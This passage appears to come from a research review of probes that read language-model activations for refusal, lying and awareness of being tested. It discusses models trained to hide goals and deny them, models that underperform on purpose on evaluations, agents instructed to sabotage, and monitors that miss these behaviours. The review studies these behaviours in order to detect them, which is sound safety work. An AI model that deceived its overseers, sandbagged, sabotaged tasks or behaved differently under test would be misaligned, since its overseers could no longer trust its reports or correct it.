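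Steering provides better evidence that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues added each direction while the model answered 200 requests, 50 of each of the four kinds in the table of harm and refusal. The model had originally refused half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The results were similar in Llama and Qwen, though a few directions had weaker effects, and the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

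Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob. Part of this similarity must come from the strength of the steering, because the directions' effects can't differ much when nearly every answer is a refusal. When the researchers used weaker steering, refusals of harmful and harmless requests again rose together, though some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

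The directions differed more in how the model refused. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to a reply that it was an AI without feelings or the ability to act in the world. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests led to a reply that it didn't understand the question. In Gemma, the first direction produced refusals about the model's abilities in all 25 test cases, and the second produced replies that the question was unclear in 76% of them. The pattern was less consistent in the other two models, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

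The measure is broad enough to count "I don't understand" as a refusal, so the 11 directions might share little more than a tendency to start a reply with something other than help.

Removing a direction reveals differences between kinds of refusal that adding it hides. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the four categories that involve missing information or the model's own limits, but far fewer in the safety categories. So the safety direction can be enough to produce a refusal without being necessary for every kind. Similarly, when a model has backup components, a component can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it.

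One possible explanation is that the directions combine the same components in different proportions. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each activation with a few features from a large set. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal. At one layer of Gemma, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. Lists this long probably include many features that barely distinguish refused from accepted requests, so the overlap may exaggerate what the categories share. But directions built from only the top ten features of each category also increased refusals, and did so much more consistently than random features.

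### What the original direction isolates

The direction that Arditi and colleagues identified is best described as the difference between a model's activations when it is about to decline a harmful request and when it is about to answer a harmless one. Near the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure it, most of that difference seems to concern the coming reply. This explains why the direction is effective for steering but a poor measure of whether the model represents a request as harmful. The direction probably also reflects some harmfulness and some alarming words, since the standard contrast varies both.

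One direction can be enough to change whether a model refuses, but other directions have much the same effect, and removing it only partly eliminates refusals unrelated to safety. Removing a refusal direction also does not always make a model comply more often. When Reblitz-Richardson removed one at a single layer of OLMo-3, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests. It refused 33 that it had previously accepted and accepted 17 that it had previously refused. Removing any of five random directions changed none of the decisions, so the refusal direction clearly matters to that model.

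The end of the request is a better place to measure for a monitor that should flag dangerous requests. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters there and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past a model's refusals. In Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests. But they note that harmfulness directions can vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a detector built from requests about weapons may not work as well for fraud.

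## Deception: separating lying from being told to lie

A researcher can see from a transcript whether a model refused a request, but not whether it lied. Most recent studies define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the label depends on both what the model writes and what it believes. In everyday usage, a lie also requires an intention to deceive (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, *Did you lie?*), which is even harder to establish than a belief.

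Lying, saying something false and following an instruction to deceive often coincide, but not always:

| What the model does | Told to lie? | Is the answer false? | Does the model believe it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Sydney" because the prompt asks for a lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers "Canberra" although the prompt asks for a lie | Yes | No | No |
| Answers "Sydney" by mistake | No | Yes | No |
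| Wrongly thinks the capital is Sydney, and answers "Canberra" to mislead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Denies a hidden goal that it has | No | Yes | Yes |

The model that answers "Canberra" to mislead is lying, even though its answer is true. Safety researchers most want to catch the lie in which a model denies having a hidden goal, which is also the only lie in the table that nobody instructed the model to tell.

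To find out what a model believes, researchers usually ask it when it has no reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues, for example, kept a trivia question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. This method is harder to apply to a hidden goal, because the model may deny the goal whenever anyone asks, and showing that it believes it has the goal is already a form of lie detection.

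Role-play also makes lying harder to define, because when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, it is unclear whose belief should count. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, call such a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

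### What an instruction pair varies

Suppose we ask about Australia's capital with either instruction, and insert either answer ourselves:

| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Told to tell the truth | True, obeys | False, disobeys |
| Told to lie | True, disobeys | False, obeys |

A model that writes its own answers about Australia's capital will mostly say "Canberra" when told to tell the truth and "Sydney" when told to lie. The difference between the two cases is the main effect of a false answer plus the main effect of the instruction, just as the usual refusal contrast combines the effects of harm and refusal. Obedience, a third property, depends on the combination of instruction and answer, so it would appear as an interaction.

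*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by keeping the answer fixed. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts, and train a probe to tell from the reply's activations which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe might get "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used a similar probe, the aim is to capture an intention to be dishonest instead of falsehood in the text.

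The two sides are unusually well matched because the replies are identical word for word. But the model never lies in the training set, and the label records only which instruction it received. A probe that separates the two sides could reflect an intention to deceive, the persona, or a trace of the word "deceptive".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the method in scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive. In one, a model acting as a stock trader uses a confidential tip and tells its manager that it relied on market analysis. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. These scenarios are very different from statements about whales, so the probe must have learned something more general than the wording of two prompts.

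The probe looks less impressive as a monitor. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method scores each response by averaging across its tokens. After they corrected this, the detection rate on role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

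### How negation revealed a second direction

Researchers studying how models represent truth had already found that one contrast could hide two directions. An early probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", failed on the same kind of statement with "not" added.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by crossing truth with polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximated the activation at the full stop as

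$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses when the statement is negated. Subtracting false statements from true ones gives

$$\text{affirmative: } 2(t_G + t_P) \qquad\qquad \text{negated: } 2(t_G - t_P)$$

In factorial-design terms, $t_G$ is the main effect of truth and $t_P$ is its interaction with polarity. A researcher who uses only affirmative statements gets the sum of the two and cannot tell that it is a sum.

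The formula also predicts when the affirmative direction will fail. If we score negated statements with it, the gap between true and false ones is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

So it ranks them correctly only if the general part is longer than the part that depends on polarity, $t_P$. If the two are equally long, the scores carry no information about truth, and if $t_P$ is longer, the ranking is reversed.

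Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from all but one of their topics and tested them on the remaining one. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. The same structure appeared in models from the Llama and Gemma families. The general direction also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data.

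In the conference version, Bürger and colleagues report that a detector based on the general direction was 95% accurate on simple lies and 82% accurate on more realistic ones. In an earlier version, they had reported 95% for the realistic lies too. The general direction may itself be a mixture, since crossing truth with a third factor, such as the language of the statement, could split it again.

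### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu shows that the same ambiguity can make a model appear to have lost track of the truth. In the experiment, the prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the answer.

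| User | Flag | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher has only ally trials, in which the model is honest, and trains one probe to predict the flag and another to predict the prescribed answer. The two labels are identical on every ally trial, so both probes have the same training data and come out the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials would not help, for the same reason that more pairs do not remove a confound.

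The two interpretations make opposite predictions for rival trials, where the labels are opposites. Imagine that two rival trials with the flag at 1 score 5 and 2, and three with the flag at 0 score 7, 6 and 3. Only one of the six pairings ranks a 1 above a 0 (5 against 3), so the AUROC for the flag is 1/6. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly where the flag is 0, so the other five pairings are correct for the answer, and its AUROC is 5/6. Barring ties, which count half each way, every pairing is right for one label and wrong for the other. Therefore

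$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{flag}}$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the flag on new rival trials, across three training runs. Because the prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite of the flag, the probe predicted that answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, predicted the flag from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

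In the models where the ranking reversed and Jayabahu plotted every layer, the ally-trained probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. This would make sense if the model represents the flag first and prepares its answer later. But aliasing doesn't always reverse the ranking. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, and the ally-trained probe still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them.

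The structure is the same as with negation, as Jayabahu notes. If we code the labels as 1 and −1, the prescribed answer is truth multiplied by the user's role, just as the polarity-sensitive term is truth multiplied by polarity.

Training a new probe for every condition can also make it look as if a prompt reversed the model's representation of the truth, when the difference is entirely in the probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each, using only ally trials. On rival trials, the AUROCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a different reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same activations, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

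The comparison between ally-only and mixed training has two limits. First, the mixed probe had about 700 examples and the ally-only probe about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers, so the result shows that the flag was still readable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Second, the prompt states the flag's value, so the mixed probe may simply read a copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model in that version deceived rivals reliably.

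Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught may not have.

Jayabahu's game also tests instruction pairs directly. Probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions still did so when the inserted reply stated no value and so could not be a lie. On the model's own answers under the deceptive instruction, two of these probes had AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080 for ranking lies above truthful answers. The two probes came from different wordings, so their scores are not directly comparable, but neither detected lying well.

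### Sarcasm, personas and recited lines

A deception probe should stay silent when a model says something false without trying to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this on two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained for Llama-3.3-70B. One came from the instruction pair and the other from role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. In every test, Gupta and colleagues labelled all the responses honest, so every alarm counted as false:

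| Task | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting a line | 87% to 100% with both probes |
| Playing a visiting alien, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% with both probes |
| Playing a medieval peasant | 4% with the instruction probe, 96% with the role-playing probe |

The recital prompt cast the model as an actor rehearsing a scene and gave it a line to repeat, such as a student's excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false information or text related to deception.

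None of these explanations fits the whole table. The paraphrasing and translation tasks also used deceptive lines from the role-playing scenarios, but they caused far fewer alarms than reciting those lines did. The peasant's account of seeing evil spirits in the dark is both false and role-played, yet the instruction probe almost never flagged it. The probes probably respond to several things.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In "wrong answers only", the model knowingly writes something false, so a detector of known falsehoods would be right to flag it, even though nobody is deceived. Flagging the recited excuse is a clearer failure, because an actor reciting a line doesn't assert it. The tests also contain no deceptive examples, so the results depend on the threshold and cannot show how well the probes would rank lies above recitals.

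von Klinski and colleagues compared true and false answers more directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions as ordinary assistants and as 15 personas with false beliefs. A Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, denies that the Earth travels around the Sun. But all the false answers came from persona prompts and all the true ones from the assistant prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label. To fix this, the researchers put both answers after the persona prompt. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed on the original comparison, and the failures were particularly common on this stricter one.

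Three further tests examined what the probes were tracking. The first used examples that rewarded wrong answers, to make the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the prompt gave a character a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. The third set truth against obedience by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and comparing "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

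All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many tracked obedience or how likely the response was, which both usually correlate with honesty in training data. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and performed best overall. The result supports their diagnosis, but they designed the probe after learning which confounds mattered, so testing it on a new confound would be more demanding.

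### Changing the instruction pair

The choice of instruction pair strongly affects what a probe can detect. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

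They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. The figures fit that view, but they would look much the same if the probes detected the wording of the instructions. Each fact appears in both prompts in a pair, so most of its contribution cancels, but the contribution of the word "deceptive" does not cancel because it appears in only one.

The probe built from the original instruction pair did worse than guessing on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Its AUROC was 0.374, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. The model truthfully admitted that Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX, and the original probe flagged the answer as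 deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe that had learned the prescribed answer would behave this way, but no one has tested whether aliasing explains the low score on MASK.

Natarajan and colleagues also argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. Across ten datasets, the original pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the pairs were picked after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they built a dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe was among the best three for eight of them. Chance would give about three, so specialisation helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the matching probe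 will be among the best.

### From instructed to spontaneous deception

Outside experiments, nobody is likely to tell a model to deceive its users. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, therefore compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with lies it told when a scenario only gave it an incentive to deceive. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, another model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

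These are the results for distinguishing honest from deceptive answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of honest and deceptive answers that a probe classifies correctly:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

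Probes transfer well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting. A related explanation is the design of the instructed setting, where the instruction predicts every label, so a probe can classify perfectly without using any information about the answer. In the spontaneous setting, honest and deceptive answers both follow prompts with an incentive, which removes that shortcut.

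Instructed and spontaneous deception differ most clearly at the last token of the prompt. At that point, a probe trained on spontaneous deception predicted whether the model would deceive in new spontaneous cases barely better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.530). The instructed and spontaneous directions were also nearly perpendicular there, but their cosine similarity rose during the response to 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Part of the overlap for fabrication could come from the false text that both settings contain. This explanation is less likely for omission, where the model can mislead without writing anything false.

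Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. Adding the instructed direction to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to only 45.9. The best directions for steering came from the last prompt token, where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception. As with made-up answers about Norlandia, a direction that controls a behaviour does not necessarily detect it. All these results come from one model, which rarely fabricated anything without an instruction.

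Lies that a model learns in training are a harder test for probes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief and to deny it when asked. One hidden belief is that the user is a woman. A model with this belief uses feminine word forms when translating into French but claims not to know the user's gender. Probes built by Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.52, close to guessing, on the trained models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probes still ranked lies somewhat above honest answers, and part of the problem was the threshold. The probes also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues merely prompted a model to keep the secret about gender, so training is not the only cause.

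### FIBS: many kinds of falsehood and a built-in contrast

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They do not claim to detect intent. In most of the training data, the label can be determined from the transcript itself, because the model contradicts either something already established in the conversation or a well-known fact.

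About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers supply both truthful and false replies:

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | True | False |
| Inaccurate | False | True |

All four combinations were equally common, so a probe that recognised only the word "Yes", or only an inaccurate earlier answer, would do no better than chance. To do better, it has to combine the two, which rules out the simplest kind of aliasing. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the true and false cases exactly and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where models had written their own lies, the researchers added replies those models had not written, so that the probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

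They often use a contrast when testing the probes as well. They append a question to the transcript $C$, insert each possible reply in turn, and subtract the probe's scores $s$:

$$\text{contrast} = s(C, \text{denial}) - s(C, \text{admission})$$

If the agent has done something wrong, the denial is false and the admission is true, so the contrast between their scores should be high. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out. This method also uses subtraction, but only to remove a bias from a detector, and the researchers can check directly whether it improves detection.

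For sabotage, they gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, told them to carry out a hidden one too. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that monitored only the agents' actions. The gap was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

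The agents were instructed to sabotage, so a probe might have detected the instruction rather than the sabotage. The design partly guards against this by counting the steps before an agent started its hidden task as innocent, even though the instruction was already in the prompt. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too. But the innocent cases also included whole runs without the instruction, so the overall AUROC does not show how well the probes separated earlier from later steps within a single run.

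Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one had. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. With only two models, the probe might have picked up some other difference between them, though the contrast would cancel a constant difference. Other tests compared the same model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have.

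Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperformed on mathematics. Cooney and colleagues had trained seven of the eight and had found them hard to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has the goal when it denies it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, its AUROC rose to 0.93.

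They explain another failure in a similar way. One model favoured a fictional cloud provider only when the prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. For users on the free tier, the probe caught just 2% of the model's denials, perhaps because the model does not "believe" it has the goal in that role. Either explanation could be right, but if every missed lie can be explained by a missing belief, no result could show that the probe had failed. The experiment on the mathematics model is useful because it tested a prediction that could have been wrong.

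These tests include only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, even though the probes did not see that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. For hidden goals, the probes were therefore effective but added little to the simpler method.

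### Designs that support a claim about deception

Comparing honest and deceptive instructions supports a claim about how a model responds to those instructions, but a claim about lying requires honest and deceptive answers that cannot be told apart from the prompt alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained such answers using multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint towards another answer and repeated the prompt until the model had both followed the hint and ignored it. Probes that read many tokens distinguished the two kinds of answer very well in all but the smallest models, and so did the models' own probabilities.

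Even when the prompt is fixed, the answers differ, so the probe could still be detecting their wording. Comparing identical denials from models with and without the goal rules this out, and using one model's denials of different goals guards against differences between models. Obedience needs a separate test, such as the one with square brackets, because following a hint is also a form of compliance.

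All of these designs need separate evidence of what the model believes, and for hidden goals that evidence is still weak. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could still help an auditor decide which transcripts to read. Cooney and colleagues distinguish this use from claiming, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The median AUROC of about 0.91 on hidden goals is far from enough to support claims of that kind.

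## Evaluation awareness: separating being tested from looking like a test

Situational awareness is a language model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. One part of this is evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell when it is being tested. This matters for safety because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them but could behave differently with users.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. Asking the model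 isn't ideal either, because the question itself suggests a test. So researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's activations, usually by contrasting test-like prompts with ordinary ones.

A prompt can look like a test without being one, as when a student pastes an exam question into a chat. A safety test may also imitate an ordinary exchange of emails. In most datasets, though, only the tests look like tests, which makes it difficult to separate being a test from looking like one.

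### The usual contrast

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built the probe that most later studies copied. In one pair of prompts, they ask Llama-3.3-70B "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and offer the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. They supply "A" as the model's answer in one prompt and "B" in the other, then subtract the activations at the answer. The prompts are nearly identical, but neither is an example of ordinary use. The difference in activations could reflect recognising a test, admitting to it, or just saying yes.

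Nguyen and colleagues tested the resulting direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half representing tests and half ordinary use. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, including every prompt from an insider-trading scenario. They suggest that models may already represent such tests as artificial.

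Two later studies used the method to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied it to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the score rose with size. They left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no steady rise. The AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased.

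The score also didn't match the models' own answers. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but when Manek asked it to classify the same prompts, only 51% of its usable answers were right.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) contrasts passages of a model's written reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, one mentioning a plausible website and the other an obviously fake one. They had another model mark the passages that raised the possibility that the user was testing the model, then trained a probe to tell these passages from ones that did not, instead of subtracting activations for the two prompts. This was sensible because the fake addresses were only a rough guide to which reasoning would mention a test. In QwQ-32B, 43% of the passages that did so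 came from prompts with plausible addresses.

Changing the model's weights along the probe's direction could raise the share of QwQ's responses that showed awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, or lower it to 0.8%. The effect on harmful behaviour differed between models. Making Qwen3-32B less aware doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks with realistic data. But QwQ had carried out 16.4% of the requests behind the suspicious passages and 38.8% of the others, so the probe's direction may partly reflect refusal. If so, changing the weights along it could change compliance even if awareness played no role.

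Nguyen and colleagues had less success with steering. When they told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt about being deployed recovered 83%. Steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature that represented Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. So a partial recovery is not good evidence that a direction is related to tests.

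### Exam format without an exam

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied a prompt's purpose (test or ordinary request) independently of its format (exam or conversation). The exam-style tests came from benchmarks of school and university questions, and the conversational requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT requests as exam questions to produce ordinary requests in exam format, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark called MuTual as conversational tests.

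A standard probe learns from only two of these cells, exam-style tests and free-form requests. Devbunova trained one probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B and another on all four cells. These are the percentages of prompts that each classified as tests:

| Prompts | Intended label | Probe trained on two cells | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from benchmarks | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
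| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | Ordinary | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| User requests as written | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first probe's classifications matched the prompt format almost perfectly. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two cells used for training. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all the requests as ordinary when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam layout. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

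The 94.5% is an error about where the prompts came from, but the model might reasonably have taken them for tests, because a request written as a multiple-choice question looks like one. The experiment shows that the standard probe can't separate a prompt's format from its purpose, but not which of the two the model represents, because nobody knows what the model took each prompt to be.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the four cells don't rule out that it learned to tell the source datasets apart by topic. Both kinds of ordinary prompt came from ShareGPT and both kinds of test came from other datasets, so the label still matches the source. People probably ask chatbots about different things than examiners do, and the rewriting changed the layout of the requests but was meant to preserve their content.

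The perfect score on the dialogues makes this explanation more likely. The opening line of a conversation contains little to suggest a test, so a probe that classifies every opening line as a test is probably using something else, such as the line's short length or the fact that it isn't a request.

The two error rates are also not directly comparable. The first probe was trained without any rewritten requests, whereas the second was tested on new examples of the kinds it had trained on. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive answers have the same advantage. A fairer test would train the probe on these four cells, then test it on the same four cells filled from new datasets. Devbunova tried both probes on two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and they classified every prompt as ordinary. Since these prompts are tests, this is evidence against the second probe detecting purpose,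 although a model may not recognise them as tests.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

If the task text is the same on both sides, the source of the prompts cannot explain a difference between them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) places the same tasks in six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gives 36 pairs, and each pair gives a difference-in-means direction.

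Noël scored the directions on the same 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used, with the measure that researchers use to compare models:

$$\text{score} = \max_{\ell}\,\left|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|$$

AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.2 because the direction separates the two groups equally well. The maximum is the score at the best layer $\ell$.

These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. The test framing is the same each time and describes a trial that human supervisors are watching. Only the ordinary framing changes:

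| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

(B stands for billions of parameters, and the correlation uses the logarithm of size.) A researcher using the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of tests, and one using the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The correlations that Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek published both fall within this range.

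A correlation over four models is fragile. In the last row it depends entirely on the smallest model, because the other three have almost the same score. But the trends are not just noise from the choice of test prompts. Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts into halves and fitted each pair's trend separately on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.776, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set. The correlations also ranged from negative to positive in two other families, from −0.622 to +0.999 across six Qwen3 models and from −0.843 to +0.995 across four OLMo-2 models.

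The directions themselves depend on the framing just as strongly. Two directions built from the same framing pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different framing pairs averaged 0.37 (an angle of about 68°), which is still far higher than for unrelated directions.

The arithmetic of subtraction explains what they share. If $e_i$ is the average activation under test framing $i$ and $o_j$ is the average under ordinary framing $j$, the direction is

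$$e_i - o_j = (\bar e - \bar o) + (e_i - \bar e) - (o_j - \bar o)$$

where the bars denote averages over the six framings on each side. The first term is common to all 36 directions, and the other two belong to the particular framings. Noël found that the common term made up 27.3% of the directions' variance, the test framing 39.9% and the ordinary framing 31.5%.

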